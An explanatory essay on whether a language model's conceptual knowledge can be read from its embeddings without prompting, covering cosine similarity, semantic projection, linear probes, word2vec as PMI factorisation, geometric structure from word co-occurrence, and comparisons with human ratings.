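# Reading a language model's conceptual knowledge from its embeddings, without prompting it

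## What embeddings are, and what it would mean to read them without asking

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program uses to represent a word or a passage of text. The list is also called a vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into vectors, transform the vectors layer by layer, and convert the result back into text. Words with similar meanings tend to lie close together in these spaces. Many researchers therefore hold that the vectors reflect what a model has learned about concepts, for instance that a whale is bigger than a mouse, and that one could read this knowledge from the numbers without asking the model anything.

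The idea of meaning as a position in space is older than language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces it to the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues, who in 1957 placed words on three scales of feeling. On such scales, "heartbreak" might score 2.5 for pleasantness, 5.7 for emotional intensity and 3.6 for control. Linguists in the same decade proposed defining a word by the words around it. Static word embeddings combine these two ideas. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce them by learning one vector per word from which words occur together. A static embedding cannot distinguish the bank of a river from a bank that lends money, because both uses share one vector.

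### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a large table. Each token's row in the table is its token embedding, a vector that is the same in every context. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, Jurafsky and Martin give a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 16,384 numbers, so the table alone holds roughly two billion numbers. To represent word order, the simplest design adds to each token embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position.

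The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 126 of them in that model. Within each layer a step called attention computes a weighted sum of information from the current token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector picks up context on its way through the stack. The vector that a model computes at a given layer for a word in its context is a hidden state. ("Embedding", used alone, covers token embeddings and hidden states alike.)

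The token embedding of "bank" is the same in "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank" as in a sentence about loans. Its hidden state a few layers up can differ, because attention has mixed in information from "pond". But in most current models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "too wide" therefore have identical hidden states at "it". A researcher who wants to know whether the model has resolved what "it" refers to must read a vector from "tired" or "wide" onwards, so even without prompting the model, the researcher has to choose which token's vector to read.

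To predict the next word, the model compares the last token's hidden state from the top layer with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In many models, these vectors are the token embeddings themselves. The comparison gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "Thanks for all the", the word "fish" might get a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two possible answers, such as "big" and "small". It shows how strongly the model leans towards one over the other, even when the word it outputs stays the same.

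### Closeness, directions and probes

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product, then divides by the lengths of both vectors:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When the entries are word counts, frequent words tend to have longer vectors and therefore larger raw dot products, which dividing by length corrects. Jurafsky and Martin use Wikipedia counts of how often "cherry", "digital" and "information" occur near "pie", "data" and "computer". They get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

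Cosine similarity gives one number for overall likeness. To read a single property, researchers look for a direction in the vector space along which they think the property varies. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose "small" sits at (1, 1) and "big" at (4, 5). The line from "small" to "big" runs along (3, 4), which has length 5. To project another word onto this line, researchers take the dot product of its vector with (3, 4) and divide by 5.

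| Word | Vector | Position on the line from "small" to "big" | Cosine with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| elephant | (6, 3) | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| ship | (1, 8) | 7.0 | 0.87 |

By cosine similarity, "elephant" is almost the same as "mouse" (0.99) and fairly unlike "ship" (0.55), while "mouse" and "ship" are even less alike (0.43). On the size line, though, "elephant" is close to "ship" and far from "mouse". The embeddings contain both relationships, and the measurement determines which one appears. The last column uses the same vectors but also divides by the length of each word's vector, which is a common choice, and "elephant" then wrongly comes out bigger than "ship".

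Real studies use many more dimensions and average over several word pairs. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, build each direction from ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and awful. They subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scale the differences to the same length and average them, so that the peculiarities of any one pair have less effect. They score a word by the cosine between its vector and that direction, as in the last column above.

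A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's embeddings. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its weights also define a direction, one learned from labelled examples instead of hand-picked opposites. If a probe succeeds on words that were not in its training data, the property is decodable. This does not show that the model uses the property. The model may not even have learned it, since the probe has parameters of its own and may have learned the task from the labels. Researchers therefore need a control, a comparison that shows how well a probe would do without the knowledge it is meant to detect.

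Probes are often scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Say a probe for "bigger than a car" gives 0.9 to "ship" and 0.4 to "elephant", which are bigger, and 0.6 to "chair" and 0.2 to "mouse", which are not. The bigger thing scores higher in three of the four pairs that match a bigger thing with a smaller one, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

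### Why not simply ask?

The obvious alternative to reading embeddings is prompting, which means giving a model a question or an instruction and scoring its answer. Prompting works well enough for finding out whether a model has heard of the Treaty of Westphalia, but an answer depends on more than the model's knowledge.

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that a model's measured knowledge depends on how the prompt is worded. The team tested BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, on a benchmark of facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth, each with one handwritten sentence to complete. BERT's top answer was Intel for "DirectX is developed by" but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "DirectX is created by". The team collected other wordings from Wikipedia and made paraphrases by translating sentences into German and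 back. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a sentence about athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points. Over the whole benchmark, the handwritten sentences scored 31.1% and a weighted combination of wordings scored 39.6%. Counting a fact as known if any of the wordings produced it raised the figure to 52.6%.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that any given prompt yields only a lower bound on what a model knows. But a prompt's score can also overestimate the model's knowledge. Always naming the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on the same test, so some right answers need no knowledge of the particular fact. Some of the 52.6% is probably also luck, because there were dozens of wordings to choose from.

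BERT is small and old, but newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked the top twenty genes from identical data under two similar wordings. The two lists were nearly identical for some models and barely overlapped for others, even when each wording gave a stable list over repeated runs. Consistent answers to one wording therefore don't show that a similar wording would produce the same answer. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports that even on the very simple task of deciding whether an item belongs to a set, the same model made different errors depending on whether the question was in English or Python code. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, cites work in which a model's personality profile changed when the answer options had numbers instead of letters. None of these results shows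 which wording, if any, brings out what the model knows.

A second difficulty is that answering questions about language is a separate skill from knowing the language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model to judge a sentence with directly measuring the probability it gives to the words. The direct measurements generally did better, and the answers became less consistent with them as the question moved further from plain word prediction. A model may thus give a higher probability to the correct sentence and still fail when asked about it, so Hu and Levy do not accept a failed prompt as proof of missing knowledge. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether the answers of 21 open models match their own probabilities better than they match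 those of a near-identical model. Both the answers and the probabilities were highly accurate, but there was no sign that the models had privileged access to their own knowledge.

Training also shapes what a model says. After training a model to predict words, developers usually tune it to follow instructions and suit human preferences, a stage Jurafsky and Martin treat separately. A model tuned to decline questions about which of two nationalities is more trustworthy will decline, whatever associations its vectors hold. This is a good reason to examine the vectors directly, though a weaker one than it seems, because tuning can alter the weights that compute the hidden states. A reading may therefore get around the refusal without recovering the model as it was before tuning.

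*AutoPrompt* (2020) prefers prompting to analyzing internal representations because prompting adds few parameters and doesn't require inspecting the model's internals, though it grants that someone has to write the prompts. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that prompting improves in larger models and that the case against introspection rests on null results. Even if that case is right, it argues, the knowledge a model uses to judge sentences may be distinct from the knowledge it uses to produce them, in which case both need to be measured. I think that is the fair reading of the evidence so far, since wording effects make answers unreliable as the only evidence but don't make the vectors better evidence.

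In practice, reading embeddings also requires the model's files. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares the concepts of more than 40 models with those of people, had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude for this reason. Outsiders can study such models only by prompting them.

### Three meanings of "without asking"

Researchers who say that they read a model without prompting it can mean rather different things.

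In the strictest case, the researcher takes the token embeddings from the model's file and computes cosines or projections without ever running the model. Kozlowski and colleagues stress that these vectors are weights, so the relations among them do not depend on any input text and affect everything the model computes. The embedding table only has vectors for single tokens, so they had to drop 59 of the 360 words in the human survey they used for comparison. Sentences have no vector in the table either, and a word with several meanings has one vector for all of them.

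In a looser case, the researcher gives the model an ordinary sentence with no question in it and records the hidden states as the model processes it. This lets the researcher study context and whole passages, but someone has to choose the sentences. Hu and Levy's probability measurements use the same kind of input, but they come from the model's output rather than an embedding.

In the loosest sense of reading embeddings without asking, the researcher prompts the model but ignores its answer. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, ran four prompts for each word, among them "Tell me about" and "Define the word", and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt, without scoring any replies. This avoids refusals and clumsy answers, but the prompt's wording still affects the vectors. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*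 (2025) starts from the hypothesis that adding an instruction to a text measurably changes the text's embeddings. Kozlowski and Boutyline partly address this concern by showing that their four prompts gave similar results. They also compute each direction as a difference between opposites that went through the same prompts, so much of the wording's effect should cancel out.

| Method | What the model receives | What the researcher records | Sense of "without asking" |
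|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines or projections of token embeddings | Nothing | Vectors in the model's file | No input |
| Probe on ordinary sentences | A sentence | Hidden states | Text without a question |
| Probability measurement | A sentence | Probabilities of its words | Text without a question, read from the output |
| Hidden states under "Tell me about…" | A request | Hidden states | Question, answer ignored |
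| Prompting | A question | The answer | None |

A probe's place in this scheme depends on the embeddings it works on. A probe on token embeddings, for example, needs no input. The same goes for the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into word scores as if it came from the top layer. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the logit lens does not always work, because the middle layers were not trained for that conversion.

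### The argument in four steps

The claim that one can read a model's conceptual knowledge from its embeddings is a series of separate claims, and people who accept one often assume the next.

1. Training puts semantic structure into the vectors. Their arrangement reflects what words mean, beyond how often they occur or how people spell them.
2. A researcher can read that structure without asking the model, in at least one of the senses above.
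3. The reading is a fact about the model, and not about the researcher's tools or wording.
4. What the researcher reads is what the model draws on when it acts.

The invented animals and ship show how the argument could hold through the second step and fail at the third. Anyone could read a size order from those vectors, but whether the elephant or the ship ranked largest depended on the researcher's choice about vector length. The same worry applies to a probe because of its training labels, and to a hidden state because of the text that produced it.

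The last step is to show that the model uses the representation, meaning that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way its supposed content predicts. A probe could find information about size in a vector even if every later layer ignored it. Kozlowski and Boutyline test for use by shifting a word's hidden states along a direction and then asking the model whether it associates the word more with, say, "beautiful" or "ugly". Their test therefore relies on a prompt, although the method it checks is meant to avoid prompting.

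## Why learning to predict words gives vectors a semantic structure

Training adjusts a language model to predict words better. It doesn't score the model's vectors for meaning, so any semantic structure in them has to come from how people use words in text. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". This idea is called the distributional hypothesis. For example, someone who reads "the florp dived under the boat and came up to breathe" can guess that a florp is an animal that swims and breathes air.

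The words that appear around a word are an imperfect guide to its meaning, since opposites such as "big" and "small" appear in much the same sentences. The distributional hypothesis also doesn't explain how a program that only predicts words learns vectors that reflect those surrounding words, though for word2vec there is a fairly exact explanation.

### What word2vec computes

Word2vec pairs each word in a text with the words around it, called its contexts. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in a pair and one for when it is the context. For each real pair, the program also makes k false pairs by drawing contexts at random. It converts the dot product of a pair's two vectors into a probability that the pair is real, then adjusts the vectors to raise that probability for real pairs and lower it for false ones.

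In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this procedure aims at. Let n(w,c) be the number of times word w occurs with context c, n(w) and n(c) their separate totals, and N the number of pairs in the whole text. The program will produce the same pair falsely about k · n(w) · n(c) / N times. If x is the dot product of the two vectors, the pair contributes this much to the total that training tries to maximize:

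n(w,c) · log σ(x) + [k · n(w) · n(c) / N] · log σ(−x)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the function that turns x into a probability. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

n(w,c) · σ(−x) = [k · n(w) · n(c) / N] · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, one can solve for x:

w · c = x = log [ n(w,c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. PMI is positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, negative if less often, and 0 if there is no association. The second term is the same for every pair. Word2vec therefore approximates a table of word associations that linguists had been computing for years with hand-written formulas, although it never builds the table.

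The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. With shorter vectors, word2vec can't fit every pair exactly, and training prioritizes frequent pairs. When Levy and Goldberg trained it on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, it missed the best possible score by 8 to 39% with 100 dimensions and by 6 to 7% with 1,000. The formula also covers only products between words and contexts, whereas people who use word2vec compare words with words. Levy and Goldberg found it intuitive that words with similar contexts get similar vectors, but knew of no formal proof.

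### A small table worked through

Suppose a text contains 64 word–context pairs, made from four words and four contexts that each occur in 16 pairs. If the pairing were random, each combination would occur 16 × 16 / 64 = 4 times on average. The table gives invented counts, with the PMI in brackets. Logarithms are to base 2, so a pair that occurs twice as often as expected by chance has a PMI of 1. We set k to 1, so log k is 0 and nothing is subtracted from the PMI.

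| | sea | boat | cage | fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | 8 (1) | 4 (0) | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) |
| shark | 4 (0) | 8 (1) | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) |
| hamster | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) | 8 (1) | 4 (0) |
| mouse | 2 (−1) | 2 (−1) | 4 (0) | 8 (1) |

Each row of PMI values already works as a vector. The cosine between "whale" and "shark" is 0.67, and between "whale" and "hamster" it is −0.67. With raw counts, the cosines would be 0.82 and 0.55, a much weaker contrast.

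In practice, word vectors have far fewer entries than there are contexts, so the table must be compressed. The standard method is singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into components, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. Here the strongest component assigns 0.87 to "whale" and "shark" and −0.87 to "hamster" and "mouse", and it splits the contexts in the same way. One number per word is enough to separate sea animals from small land animals, though nobody supplied those categories. Compression also fills gaps in the table. "Whale" and "boat" have no association in the original table, but the product of their compressed vectors is 0.75, because the similar word "shark" is associated with "boat".

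A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, so practitioners often replace all negative values with zero. In this table, that would leave "whale" and "shark" with nothing in common, because they are alike only in the contexts where both appear less often than chance would predict. Replacing negative values does little harm with the thousands of contexts in a real text. A version of this method performed slightly better than word2vec on several of Levy and Goldberg's tests. Word2vec was still better than singular value decomposition at analogies.

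### From pairs of words to whole contexts

In a language model, the last token's hidden state takes over the role of the context vector. A word's logit is the dot product of that hidden state, h, with the word's output vector. For one training example, the direction in which h would have to move to improve the prediction is

output vector of the actual next word − average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities

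"The organism that grows roots is" and "The organism that has green leaves is" have many of the same continuations. Training therefore pushes their hidden states in similar directions. Similarly, words that follow the same contexts come to have similar output vectors.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) turned this intuition into a theory. Zhao and Thrampoulidis take a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, enter a 1 if the word ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise, and then subtract each column's average. They argue that the components of the resulting table determine how both the output vectors and the final hidden states are arranged. In a toy language made of sentences like the two above, the strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next one separated mammals from other animals.

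Models also learn the strongest components first. In a simplified version of the problem, the time a model needs to learn a component is inversely proportional to the component's strength. A small two-layer model followed this pattern. It could tell animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, and it learned distinctions such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th. On samples of children's stories and Wikipedia, most single components had no recognizable meaning, but combining the plus and minus signs of the top five to seven produced sensible groups, including past-tense verbs, months and units of measurement.

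It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, but Llama 3.1 405B has only about one dimension for every eight tokens. The theory also assumes that each hidden state can be adjusted independently, whereas a network has to compute all of them with one set of weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found meaningful groups in the vectors of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but they decomposed the trained vectors because the full table was impractical to build. Their result therefore does not test whether the table predicts the vectors.

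### Circles, maps and family trees

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shapes that word vectors form from regularities in text. For example, how strongly two months are associated in text depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March are associated about as strongly as June and August. The paper shows that vectors trained on such statistics must place the months on a circle.

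An example with the four seasons shows why. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Multiplying this four-by-four table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, gives (3, 0, −3, 0), which is the same pattern tripled. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also tripled. A pattern that the table only rescales is one of its components, and the scaling factor is the component's strength. The other two components have a strength of 1. If we use the two stronger components as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). These points are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

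For the twelve months, the components become sine and cosine waves. Unlike months, years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and weaker, faster waves add ripples to it. For places, the strongest components vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover positions from such waves, and that its error shrinks as it uses more of them. The shapes they predicted closely matched those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and of language models' hidden states.

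When every co-occurrence of one month with another was deleted from the Wikipedia statistics, the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. So vectors can reflect a relation between two words that never occur together, which makes the structure much harder to explain as a list of memorized pairs.

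*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies similar reasoning to categories. Nava and Wyart use WordNet, a database that links nouns by the relation "is a kind of", and find that words closer together in it co-occur more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism". In their sample of organisms, the average association falls to about 29% of its previous value with each extra step. If association depends only on the number of steps, the components must split the hierarchy from the top down. The first component is roughly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart report this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

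In an earlier theory by Park and colleagues, the direction from "fish" to "bird" is at right angles to the direction for "animal" because moving from "fish" toward "bird" should change which animal the model names without changing how likely it is to name an animal. Nava and Wyart show that word counts alone produce approximately the same right angles. Finding them in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling categories.

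### Categories as overlapping regions

Cosine similarity is a poor way to express that all eagles are birds, because "eagle" is as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "eagle". In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) proposes an alternative based on attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction d and a threshold t, and a thing with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ t. The points that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A category is the region where several half-spaces overlap. For example, birds of prey lie where "can fly" and "hunts" overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so the more specific category falls inside the more general one.

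Real vectors do not separate so cleanly, so Xiong uses a graded score. Let a(m) and b(m) be the strengths with which categories A and B project onto attribute m, scaled so that each category's list of strengths has length 1. Then

inclusion of A in B = Σ φ(b(m)) · σ(a(m)) / Σ φ(b(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + e^x)

The inclusion of A in B is an average of how well A satisfies each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are strong in B. Suppose "eagle" scores 0.71 on both flying and hunting, while "bird" scores 1 on flying and 0 on hunting. The inclusion of "eagle" in "bird" is then 0.67, and that of "bird" in "eagle" is 0.62. Unlike the cosine, the score can change when the two words are swapped.

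Xiong tested the idea on five areas of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Xiong used OpenAI's GPT-4o to supply the attribute labels and a linear method to learn each direction from labelled examples. The results are in F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a method finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives.

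| Task | Learned directions | Simple averages | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing have the attribute? | 70–83 | 50–68 | 45–50 |
| Does one category include the other? | 57–77 | 51–67 | 33–51 |

Learned directions scored higher than simple averages in every case except inclusion among plants with Mistral 7B, where they scored 57.1 and simple averages scored 60.5. Scores were generally higher for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition.

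Xiong also proves that half-spaces of this kind always yield a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two categories have a narrowest category that contains both and a broadest one that both contain. The theorem is weak evidence about language models, because any yes/no table of things and attributes yields a lattice, even a random one. The main evidence is the agreement with WordNet, but it depends on another model's labels and on directions fitted partly with those labels, and neither baseline shows how well static word vectors would have done.

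In an earlier study, *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) gave fill-in-the-blank models sentence templates about animals and what they can do. They then built a hierarchy from the probabilities of the words that filled the blanks, without fitting directions. They argue that models learn categories mainly from attributes and only rarely from definitions. People seldom write the word "raptor", but they often write that some bird flies or hunts. The method can also find categories without a common name, such as birds that swim and hunt. But it relies on fill-in sentences and output probabilities, so it is closer to prompting than to reading embeddings.

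### Whether the structure lasts through training

The argument about next-word prediction depends on different contexts sharing continuations. Short contexts do, but a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so training pairs it with a single next word. When each example has only one answer and all answers are equally frequent, a theory known as neural collapse predicts that long training will erase semantic structure from the last layer. All examples with the same answer should converge on one vector, and the vectors for different answers should end up equally far apart, so in an image classifier, cars would be as far from trucks as from dogs.

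In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this with small models and invented languages. In the simplest language, an input consists of an ID number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle", and the one correct answer is "Red_Circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight possible answers. Red circles and red squares have no answer in common, so shared continuations cannot make their hidden states similar. Early in training, the hidden states still grouped by shared colour and shape. In the largest model, this pattern was clear after 30 passes through the data. After 10,000 passes it had weakened, and the hidden states had moved towards equal separation. The semantic pattern could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

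The experiment is evidence against the assumption that more training always makes the last layer more semantic. It also gives researchers a reason to examine middle layers, where the pressure to produce one specific next word is weaker. It does not follow that large language models lose their semantic structure, because they normally see most of their training text only a few times and have vastly more contexts to fit than these toy models had.

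### What the predictions leave open

The theories so far explain why some semantic structure should appear, but they do not imply that every distance or angle between vectors is meaningful, as a short derivation shows.

Let h be the final hidden state and w a word's output vector, so that the logit is wᵀh, their dot product. Choose any invertible matrix A, that is, any stretching, shearing or rotation that one can undo. Multiply every final hidden state by A and every output vector by its inverse transpose, A^(−T). The new logit is

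(A^(−T) w)ᵀ (A h) = wᵀ A^(−1) A h = wᵀ h

Every logit stays the same, for every word and every text, so no test of the model's answers could distinguish the two versions. Xiong starts from this fact and adds that subtracting the same vector from every output vector also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits for a given context by the same amount. If a model also uses its output vectors as token embeddings, one can keep the old table for the input and change only the output.

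The cosines between words can change even when the word–context products don't. In the animal table, each word's vector can be its row of PMI values, and each context's vector can have a single 1 in its own column. The products then match the table, and the cosine between "whale" and "shark" is 0.67. Alternatively, each word's vector can have a single 1 in its own place, and each context's vector can be its column of the table. The products are the same, but the cosine between any two of the four words is 0.

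Training can favour some vectors over others that give the same predictions. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, for example. In each of the two versions of the animal table, the squared vector entries add up to 16. Dividing the strength of each component evenly between words and contexts lowers the total to 12, the lowest possible, and the cosine between "whale" and "shark" is then 0.33. For next-word prediction, Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that a small penalty leads to the same kind of even split, which is unique except for rotations, and these do not change cosines. A trained model's cosines are therefore not arbitrary, but they depend on the training method as well as the text, and we cannot confirm them from the model's behaviour. Levy and Goldberg found that the even split did much better on semantic tests than the standard one, but they had no theoretical explanation for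 this.

Any invertible linear transformation of the vectors preserves some of their structure. A linear probe can still produce the same output if its weights are transformed to match. Half-spaces remain half-spaces, and parallel differences between pairs of words stay parallel. The circle of months may become an ellipse, but the months keep their order around it. Claims about which properties a linear probe can read from a model are therefore safer than claims that one concept is nearer to another.

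A few coordinates with large values can also dominate the cosine. In the invented size example, "mouse" at (3, 1) and "ship" at (1, 8) have a cosine of 0.43. Giving both a third coordinate of 30 raises the cosine to 0.97, although the added coordinate does not distinguish a mouse from a ship. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector before comparing them removes a constant like this one, but it does not help when a large coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency.

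### When word counts already contain the structure

If word co-occurrence produces circles, maps and hierarchies, then finding these structures in a language model may reveal more about the text than about the model. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama 2. It acknowledged that earlier work had recovered coordinates from word statistics, but considered those results weak and limited to a few hundred well-known cities.

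Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the comparison on their data, which covers 39,585 places and 37,539 people. He used two kinds of static vectors. The first kind is the average of the vectors for the words in a name. The second is a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the article's links and the words around links to it, so places with the same name have different vectors. The table gives the typical error for places and R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for.

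| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| One static vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors can be used to predict where places are, even though they have no access to a map. Some of this success comes from clues such as spelling. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British forms like "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for the names of American universities. Much of the rest comes from recognizing the country, since guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96 or more. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of a probe's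 training, the probe's predictions for places there were no better than guessing those places' average position, whether the vectors were static or not.

The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to a place, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which place is meant. The article vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the data. Barenholtz concludes only that a probe's success cannot establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, not that it lacks one. He reports similar results for sentences about pain and stories about emotions, where static vectors again recovered much, but not all, of what probes find in language models.

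Karkada and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from much the same facts, writing that models trained only on text evidently develop a form of perceptual grounding, such as an internal colour wheel. That seems too strong for the evidence, since their own theory derives these shapes for word2vec, which has no later layers that could use a colour wheel or a map. Word2vec cannot answer whether Oslo is north of Rome, even if a probe can read the answer from its vectors.

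Comparing a language model with static vectors is a fairer way to measure what the model has added. Llama 2's typical error in locating places is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors, but most of its advantage over averaged word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Within countries, all the vectors order places poorly, though Llama 2's do better than the others.

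## Comparing the geometry with human judgements and with other models

For most conceptual knowledge, researchers check embeddings against people's judgements or the embeddings of other models, because there is no definitive record of how dangerous an alligator is or how much a hammer resembles an axe. By contrast, anyone can use a map to check where a probe has placed Oslo and Rome.

### Ranking things along a line

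Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested how well word embeddings match common opinion about ordinary things. Their method, semantic projection, is a more careful version of the size line on which "mouse", "elephant" and "ship" had positions. Three words stand for each end of a scale, for example "small", "little" and "tiny" against "large", "big" and "huge". Subtracting each low word from each high word gives nine differences, and their average is the direction:

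s = (1/9) Σᵢ Σⱼ (highᵢ − lowⱼ) = (average of the high words) − (average of the low words)

A thing with vector x then scores x · s. If the ends are "safe, harmless, calm" and "dangerous, deadly, threatening", the same vectors give a ranking by danger. A dolphin and an alligator should be far apart in this ranking, although they are similar in size.

The method needs both ends of the scale. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, the high end is m + s/2, and projecting onto it alone gives x · m + (x · s)/2. The term x · m reflects how strongly a word goes with size adjectives, whether big or small, and it can outweigh the other term. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.06.

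The main experiments used GloVe vectors and nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather phenomena, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories had 50 members. The team paired each category with some of 17 features: age, arousal, cost, danger, gender, intelligence, location (indoors or outdoors), political partisanship, religiosity, size, speed, temperature, pleasantness, loudness, wealth, weight and wetness. For each pairing, such as animals by danger, 25 people rated every member of the category on a slider. The team dropped four of the 56 pairings, including clothing by size, because the raters hardly agreed.

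Over the remaining 52 pairings, the median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Grand and colleagues also counted how often the projection put two things in the same order as people did. The median was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by location, both no better than chance. In 32 pairings, the match was significantly better than chance on both measures.

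Disagreement among people explains little of the shortfall, since the average ratings of one half of the raters typically correlated at 0.94 with those of the other half. Adjusted for this disagreement, the projections captured 27% of the variation that a perfect method could have. The successes don't depend only on extreme cases such as whales and mice. Removing the ten most extreme members from each of the 32 successful pairings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, and it also made people's ratings less reliable.

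The choice of opposites may explain some of the failures. The cosine between one of a feature's nine difference vectors and the mean of the other eight averaged only 0.53. That is much higher than the 0.10 for lines from different features, but the direction from "tiny" to "huge" is clearly not the same as the direction from "little" to "large". A failed projection could therefore mean that the embedding lacks the information or that the researchers picked unhelpful words.

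The team repeated the experiments with four other embeddings, including hidden states from BERT and from ELMo, an earlier model that also takes context into account.

| Embedding | Type | Median correlation | Median share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Static | 0.47 | 65% |
| BERT | Hidden states | 0.42 | 65% |
| FastText | Static | 0.41 | 64% |
| word2vec | Static | 0.33 | 62% |
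| ELMo | Hidden states | 0.26 | 59% |

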